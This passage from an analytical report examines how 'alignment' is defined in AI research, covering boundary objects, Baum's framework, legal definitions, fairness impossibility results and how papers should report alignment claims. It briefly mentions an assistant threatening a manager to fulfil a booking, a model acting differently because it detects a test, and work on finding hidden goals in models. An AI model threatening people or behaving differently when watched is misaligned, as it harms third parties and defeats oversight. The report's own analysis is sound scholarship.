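A loose term may even help people cooperate. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer made a similar argument in a 1989 study of a zoology museum at Berkeley in the early twentieth century. The museum relied on professional biologists, amateur collectors, trappers, a wealthy patron and university administrators, who had different reasons for taking part. Trappers wanted payment, for example, while the director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence for his ideas about how environments shape evolution.

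These groups worked together using what Star and Griesemer call boundary objects, which are flexible enough for each group to use in its own way but stable enough for everyone to recognise. California itself was one. The collectors' maps of the state looked like road maps and showed campsites and trails. The biologists' maps had the same outline but were shaded to show ecological zones.

"Alignment" may work in a similar way. A researcher who studies biased chatbots and one who fears an AI takeover can attend the same conference and borrow each other's training methods without agreeing on when a system is aligned. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics and safety researchers meet most directly on value alignment, which fits this idea. But their finding doesn't show that having a loose term brought the researchers together, since the subject might have done so under any name.

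The comparison also has limits. A boundary object is loosely defined across groups but precisely defined within each one. Grinnell's biologists, for example, knew what they meant by an ecological zone. Many alignment papers leave their aims unclear even to specialists in the same area, and in those papers "alignment" looks more like what Kirk and colleagues call an empty signifier.

Grinnell also required the museum's collectors to record where and when they caught each animal, in a standard format. Star and Griesemer thought both these standard methods and the boundary objects mattered. A trapper could ignore Grinnell's ideas about evolution, but not his instructions for labelling a skin. Alignment researchers could likewise standardise what they record about each system they study without agreeing on a precise definition of "alignment".

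### Baum's attempt to unite the meanings

In *Disentangling AI Alignment*, Baum (2025) tries to fit the rival meanings into one framework. He treats "aligned" as incomplete until a writer specifies an aim, a constituency and a scope. The aim is the kind of standard the system has to meet, such as safety, ethics, legality or the user's intent. The constituency is the person or group whose standards the system is judged by. The scope is either the outcome or the execution, meaning how the system produced the outcome. Aim and constituency correspond roughly to what this report calls target and principal.

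In Baum's example, Peter asks his AI assistant, Adam, to book a table at his wife's favourite restaurant for their anniversary. Adam gets the table, so the outcome is aligned with what Peter wanted. But Adam may have threatened the shift manager to get it. If Peter approves of the threat, Adam's execution of the task is aligned with Peter too, although it seriously violates society's moral standards. The outcome may also be misaligned with the wishes of someone else who had hoped for that table.

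Baum makes alignment a matter of degree. Once someone has chosen an aim and a particular standard, a system is more aligned when a larger share of its behaviour in the relevant situations meets that standard. If the aim is legality and the standard is the traffic code, a delivery robot that obeys the code on 950 journeys out of 1,000 is more aligned than one that obeys it on 900. This definition is clear, but it counts every lapse equally, so a robot that once parked illegally would be as aligned as one that once ran someone over.

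He also describes a more ambitious ideal, "all-things-considered" alignment, which requires a system to satisfy all the potentially conflicting standards together. To show why morality alone isn't enough, he imagines that philosophers discover the true moral theory, a divine designer confirms it, and engineers build it into every robot. The Jones family sends a robot out for the weekly shopping, and it doesn't come back. The theory requires robots to help those in greatest need, so it has gone to dig wells and hand out medical supplies.

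Baum's framework doesn't determine what the robot should have done. He writes that it isn't obvious that any one aim should override the others. He thinks it may be permissible to build a robot that takes its owner's wishes into account "in a proportionate way", but doesn't specify the proportion. He considers fair public deliberation a promising way to find acceptable norms.

Baum also suggests that perfect all-things-considered alignment may be logically impossible, because different standards may require incompatible actions. He doesn't prove this, but single cases are easy to construct. If the law requires a robot to report its owner's crime and the owner wants it to keep quiet, the robot can't satisfy both. The framework would help two people identify exactly where they disagree about such a robot, but it wouldn't settle who was right.

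### How "AI system" became a legal term

Lawmakers don't have to wait for academics to agree on a definition, as the history of "AI system" that Sun and colleagues traced back to the OECD shows. Krafft and colleagues (2019), whose work Sun and colleagues cite, found that researchers favoured definitions based on technical functions, while policymakers preferred comparisons with human thinking and behaviour. The OECD published one of the main documents in that history the same year, and governments adopted its approach despite the disagreement.

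Adopting a definition moved some of the arguments to regulators and courts. The European Commission has had to publish guidelines explaining the Act's definition of an AI system. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It held them responsible, rather than the developers of the underlying language model, because the parts added to the model had drawn out the obscene replies. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, partly over the personal data used to train its underlying model. It lifted the ban after OpenAI gave users more information, although the data may have remained in the model.

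A parliament could define alignment as it defined AI systems, and its definition would bind companies whether or not researchers liked it. If the law referred only to "human intent", a court would eventually have to decide whose intent counts. Lawmakers couldn't rely on revisions to fix the wording, because Sun and colleagues found that revisions of the OECD's definitions had made the ambiguities worse.

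"Alignment" would also be harder to define in law than "AI system", because "aligned" is usually a term of praise and "AI system" is not. A parliament that defined alignment would be taking a position on what AI ought to do.

### Precise definitions that conflict

People can define a concept exactly and still disagree about it, so vagueness isn't the only obstacle. Some American courts use software to predict which defendants will commit another crime. Researchers have proposed several mathematical definitions of fairness for such software, and Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that some of them conflict.

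Suppose the software flags some defendants as high-risk. The base rate, p, is the share of a group that reoffends. The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false-negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders the software fails to flag, and the false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders it flags. It seems fair for each of PPV, FNR and FPR to be the same in every group.

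In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the software correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. These correct flags are a share PPV of all the flags, so for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones. Multiplying gives the number of people flagged by mistake. Dividing that by the number of non-reoffenders, (1 − p)N, gives Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

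In a hypothetical example, the software has the same predictive value, 0.8, and the same miss rate, 0.2, for two groups of 1,000 people. Half the people in group A and a fifth of those in group B reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged by mistake | 100 | 40 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
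| False-positive rate | 100/500 = 0.20 | 40/800 = 0.05 |

A person in group A who would never reoffend is four times as likely to get a high-risk label as a similar person in group B. Adjusting the software can't fix this while keeping the other two figures equal, because the other quantities in the identity determine the false-positive rate. The conflict disappears only if the groups have the same base rate or the software never flags anyone by mistake.

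In the data Chouldechova studied, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If a risk score had equal predictive values and miss rates for both groups, its false-positive rate would therefore have to be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

The identity shows that people have to choose between these definitions, but not which one to choose. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues that the false-positive rate is a poor guide to how well a group is doing. In the example above, suppose the police arrest another 500 very low-risk people from group A, and the software flags none of them. The false-positive rate falls from 20% (100/500) to 10% (100/1,000), but the same 100 people are still wrongly flagged, and 500 more people have been arrested.

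No similar theorem seems to be known for the rival definitions of alignment. Chouldechova could derive hers because the fairness measures are all ratios of the same four counts, which come from sorting people by whether the software flagged them and whether they reoffended. Definitions of alignment have no such shared counts. Christiano's definition is about what a system is trying to do, which nobody can yet measure reliably. Arbital's depends on results that may take years to appear, and Gabriel's depends on moral principles that people dispute.

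The definitions of alignment are also compatible in some realistic settings. An assistant that understands a kind, law-abiding user and does what she wants, with good results, can satisfy all of them. They conflict when someone like the fraudster asks for something harmful, or when a well-meaning system makes a mistake.

Impossibility results do exist for some parts of the problem. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. His theorem raises a difficulty for aligning an AI with the preferences of a whole society, but it doesn't show that preferences conflict with intentions or values. Baum also cites Marcus Arvan's argument that testing can never establish whether a system is aligned, which is a claim about what people can know.

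Researchers could prove that two definitions conflict if they turned them into scores. Suppose one score is the share of requests a model fulfils and the other is the share of harmful requests it refuses. If 5% of requests are harmful, a model that refuses every harmful request can fulfil at most 95% of all requests, so no model can score 100% on both. But a supporter of intent alignment could object that the first score doesn't measure intent alignment, because the operator never intended the model to help with harmful requests.

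### Where one definition would help

A single definition helps most when a few people have to judge a system together. A company and its auditor need to agree on what the auditor will test, and a company and a customer who has paid for an "aligned" assistant need to agree on what that word means. They don't need anyone else to accept their definition, but regulators who want to compare companies need a common one, specific enough that different auditors get the same result for the same model. Regulators may do better to require particular behaviours, such as stopping when told to, and leave the word "alignment" out of the rules.

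Researchers who want to combine results on a narrow topic, such as whether language models stay within the limits their users set, would benefit from a common definition. It is less clear what they would gain from sharing it with people who study social media or superintelligence, since nobody could pool the results anyway. For a conference or research programme that wants to attract all these people, the loose definition about human intentions and values is probably good enough, and a stricter one would turn some of them away.

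A definition is least useful for deciding whose values an AI should follow. The two officials who disagree about who deserves a scholarship would gain nothing if a standards body wrote one official's answer into the meaning of "aligned", because the other official would make the same case again in different words.

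## How to say what a paper means by alignment

Someone who reads that a new training method "improves alignment" often can't tell whether to agree, because the paper doesn't explain what improved. A few sentences of explanation are usually enough to fix this, and they don't require an agreed definition of alignment.

Jha and colleagues ask authors to identify what they are aligning and what it has to match, and Dönmez and Falenska add for whom. Both teams also want authors to separate the ideal from whatever they measured in its place. Their advice suggests a short procedure:

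1. State the object, target and principal.
2. Name the measure that stands in for the target, such as a rating or a test score, and describe any instructions the raters received.
3. Say which people and situations the result covers.
4. List what you did not test, especially anything readers are likely to assume "alignment" includes.
5. Use a qualified term, such as "intent alignment", if one fits the evidence. If none does, describe the result without the word.

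The third step covers the software around a model as well as its users. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) imagine two medical products built on the same model. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies first. The products respond differently to a question about mixing two drugs, and no test of the model alone could show this.

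They also tested three models on the same 15 medical, legal and technical requests under four sets of background instructions. Two coders, who didn't know which instructions a model had received, scored each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it helped the user check it. On vague requests, telling Claude Opus 4.7 to show its assumptions and uncertainties raised its average from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under all four sets. Each average comes from only 12 transcripts, but all 12 of Claude's with that instruction scored 2, which is unlikely to be luck.

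Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that authors should replace "model M is aligned" with a score for a particular model, with particular instructions and tools, in a particular setting. They also argue that a test of the model alone sets an upper bound on claims about the finished product. Their own experiment counts against this, since Claude did much better with the extra instructions than without them, which shows that testing the model alone can also underestimate the product.

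Authors should also report the parts of a composite measure separately. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) recommends this after reviewing 445 benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. Alignment benchmarks often measure something contested, such as "harmlessness". Suppose a model's helpfulness score rises from 60 to 80 while its harmlessness score falls from 80 to 70. The average rises from 70 to 75, so a paper that reports only the average will present the model as better aligned even though it has become more harmful.

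Reviewers can try to complete the same five steps from the paper alone, then replace "alignment" in the abstract with the name of the measure and check whether the conclusion still follows. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept "not measured" as an honest answer on their reporting form, and admit that authors could abuse it. But if authors write "not measured" beside every question about how people use the product and still call the product aligned, a reviewer can see the contradiction.

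### Four ways to collect ratings

Many alignment studies depend on people's judgements of a model's answers, and Kirk and colleagues classify these studies by two choices. The first is whether raters simply say which answer is better (broad dimensions) or judge a named trait such as honesty (specific dimensions). The second is whether detailed guidelines define "better" or the trait for raters (prescriptive definitions) or raters apply their own definitions (descriptive definitions). Datasets exist for all four combinations.

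| | Prescriptive definitions | Descriptive definitions |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad dimensions** | Stiennon and colleagues' summaries: raters chose the best summary, with detailed guidance on what makes one good | Stanford Human Preferences: Reddit users voted for posts they liked, for whatever reasons they had |
| **Specific dimensions** | Nakano and colleagues' WebGPT data: raters judged how helpful answers were, after a video and detailed instructions | Bai and colleagues' data: raters judged helpfulness and harmlessness, and decided for themselves what those words meant |

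Kirk and colleagues don't rank the four approaches. Guidelines suit a company that wants to enforce one policy, while open ratings suit researchers who want to know how people differ. Specific traits are easier to choose when a model has a narrow use, such as summarising fiction. A broad question may reveal something researchers hadn't considered, but it doesn't show why people preferred an answer, and raters may just pick the longer answer.

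The choice of definitions also affects how to interpret disagreement between raters. A rater who disagrees has probably made a mistake if the guidelines fix one meaning, but if raters apply their own meanings, their disagreement is part of the result. Papers sometimes treat disagreement both ways. For example, Kirk and colleagues found that a paper by Ziegler and colleagues describes judging a summary as subjective and, on the same page, discusses averaging away the "noise".

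This choice also helps identify the principal. Data collected under strict guidelines mostly reflects the views of whoever wrote the guidelines, while open ratings reflect the views of the raters. A company that tells its raters to prefer cautious answers shouldn't report the result as what people want.

Some datasets are hard to classify as specific or broad. The documentation for the Stanford dataset describes votes as a sign of helpfulness, which would make the dataset specific, but Kirk and colleagues class it as broad because nobody told Reddit's users to vote for helpful posts.

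### Rewriting a claim

A hypothetical paper claims that "our method improves alignment by 12%". In its study, forty paid raters in the United States compared pairs of answers to everyday questions in English about cooking, travel and homework. One answer in each pair came from the model under study and the other from a rival model that never changed, and the raters chose the one they thought was better. They preferred the studied model's answer in 500 of 1,000 pairs before training and in 560 of another 1,000 after it.

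The object is the model's answers to single questions, the target is the raters' preferences, and the principal is these forty people. In Kirk and colleagues' terms, the ratings are broad and descriptive.

The number needs attention too. A rise from 50% to 56% is a 12% increase, but many readers would take "12%" to mean 12 percentage points, which is twice the real gain of 6. The standard error of the gain is

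√(0.50 × 0.50/1,000 + 0.56 × 0.44/1,000) ≈ 0.022

or 2.2 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 1.6 to 10.4 points. Only 16% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed gave uncertainty estimates or used statistical tests to compare results. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because it treats all 2,000 judgements as independent although each rater made 50 of them.

The average could also hide a split between raters. If half of them preferred the trained model's answers 70% of the time and the other half only 42% of the time, the average would still be 56%. The second group might well prefer the model as it was before training. Since these raters applied their own standards, the paper should report any such split.

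No qualified term fits well. "Intent alignment" would be wrong because nobody examined what the model was trying to do. "Preference alignment" sounds better, but Jha and colleagues use it for an AI that itself has desirable preferences, or something like preferences, whereas Xiao and Zhu's textbook uses "human preference alignment" for training a model on people's choices. "Rater preference" avoids the confusion. The authors could write:

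> Raters preferred our model's answers to those of a fixed comparison model in 50% of pairs before training and 56% after (a gain of 6 percentage points, 95% interval about 2 to 10). The raters were 40 paid adults in the United States, who chose the better answer to everyday questions in English and were given no guidelines for choosing. We did not test whether the answers were more truthful or merely longer, whether other people would prefer them, how the model handles harmful requests or long conversations, or what goals it may have.

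This version is much longer than the original. A crowded abstract could keep just the first two sentences and leave the list of untested matters to the paper's discussion of limitations.

### Claims that go beyond the evidence

The original claim invites readers to assume more than the study found, and authors often make the same mistakes themselves.

One mistake is to treat raters' preferences as their values. A rater may click on a flattering answer even though she values honesty, and the data contains only the click. Dönmez and Falenska advise authors who measured only general preferences not to write "human values" unless they can justify treating those preferences as values. A study that collects such ratings could also ask the raters to complete an established questionnaire about values, then check whether the answers they chose fit the values they reported.

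Authors also move from claims about users to claims about humanity. The forty raters weren't even users of the model, because they judged answers to questions other people had written. Kirk and colleagues point out that open ratings can look like a grassroots exercise when they come from a few American crowdworkers or from volunteers on the internet. To support a claim about humanity, a paper would need raters from many countries and an explanation of how their ratings were combined when they disagreed.

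The third mistake is to infer goals from behaviour in a test. Suppose a model refuses all 500 fraudulent requests that an auditor sends. It may have a goal of avoiding harm, it may have learned to recognise the usual wording of such requests, or it may have worked out that it was being tested. The auditor could reword the requests and remove any signs of a test. If the model still refused, the last two explanations would become less likely, but the auditor would still have observed only refusals. The auditor can safely report that the model refused all 500 requests, but the claim that it doesn't want to help fraudsters is a hypothesis.

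### Five recommendations and a dispute about reviewers

Jha and colleagues recommend that researchers and conferences:

- avoid treating policy goals as if they were research topics
- acknowledge differences in method
- specify what they are aligning and to what, list the subareas of alignment separately, and choose reviewers for each accordingly
- use qualified terms for alignment and for the sources of harm
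- explain the different meanings to policymakers and the public

They illustrate the first with "gradual disempowerment", the worry that people will slowly lose influence to AI. This describes an outcome for society, but a laboratory study has to measure something about a model, such as how readily it flatters users. Reducing flattery might keep people from developing private delusions. But it might also give AI companies more power to overrule their users' beliefs, which someone worried about disempowerment could equally oppose. Researchers therefore can't tell from the policy goal alone which behaviour to aim for.

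The second recommendation is that researchers say how far they are extrapolating, which gives their critics something more precise to dispute. Critics complain that research on AI takeover is speculative. Jha and colleagues reply that predicting how a biased or addictive system will affect society also involves speculation, though less of it.

Terms that specify the source of a harm matter because different sources need different remedies. Training a face-recognition system on more varied photographs may reduce its errors, but it won't stop a police force from misusing an accurate system.

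The advice about reviewers is the most contentious. Jha and colleagues expect separate pools of reviewers to match papers with the right expertise, and they cite Roytburg and Miller's finding that ethics and safety researchers form distinct clusters. Separate pools could help, because a reviewer who considers AI takeover a fantasy may reject a careful paper on deception just because of its subject, and one who worries only about takeover may dismiss a careful paper on bias as product improvement.

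Roytburg and Miller draw the opposite lesson from the same finding. They want joint conference tracks and "mixed review panels", and they see separate tracks as a sign of how deep the division already is. Separate reviewer pools could deepen it, because authors would no longer have to explain "alignment" to a reviewer who uses the word differently. Papers that belong to both fields would also have no obvious track.

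Neither team tested how either arrangement affects reviews. A reasonable compromise would be to give each paper two reviewers from its own subarea and one from another. The outside reviewer would judge only whether a reader can tell what the authors aligned, to what and for whom, not whether the paper is important. A conference could try this on a random half of its submissions and compare how clearly the published papers in each half explain those three things. If the outside reviewers mostly complained about the choice of topic, separate pools would look better.

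### When every paper is precise

Suppose two teams follow all this advice. One reports the 6-point gain in rater preference. The other reports a method that finds hidden goals in 8 of 10 models trained to have them. A charity can fund only one team, and each team thinks its own work addresses the more important kind of alignment.

The precise wording helps the charity see what it would be paying for and prevents either team from claiming the other's results. But the charity can't choose between the projects on wording alone. Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge a similar limit to their framework. Social science can clarify how values, norms and moral judgements differ, but not which should govern an AI system. The charity would still have to judge how likely a takeover is and what better answers to everyday questions are worth, and the two teams may give it opposite advice on both.
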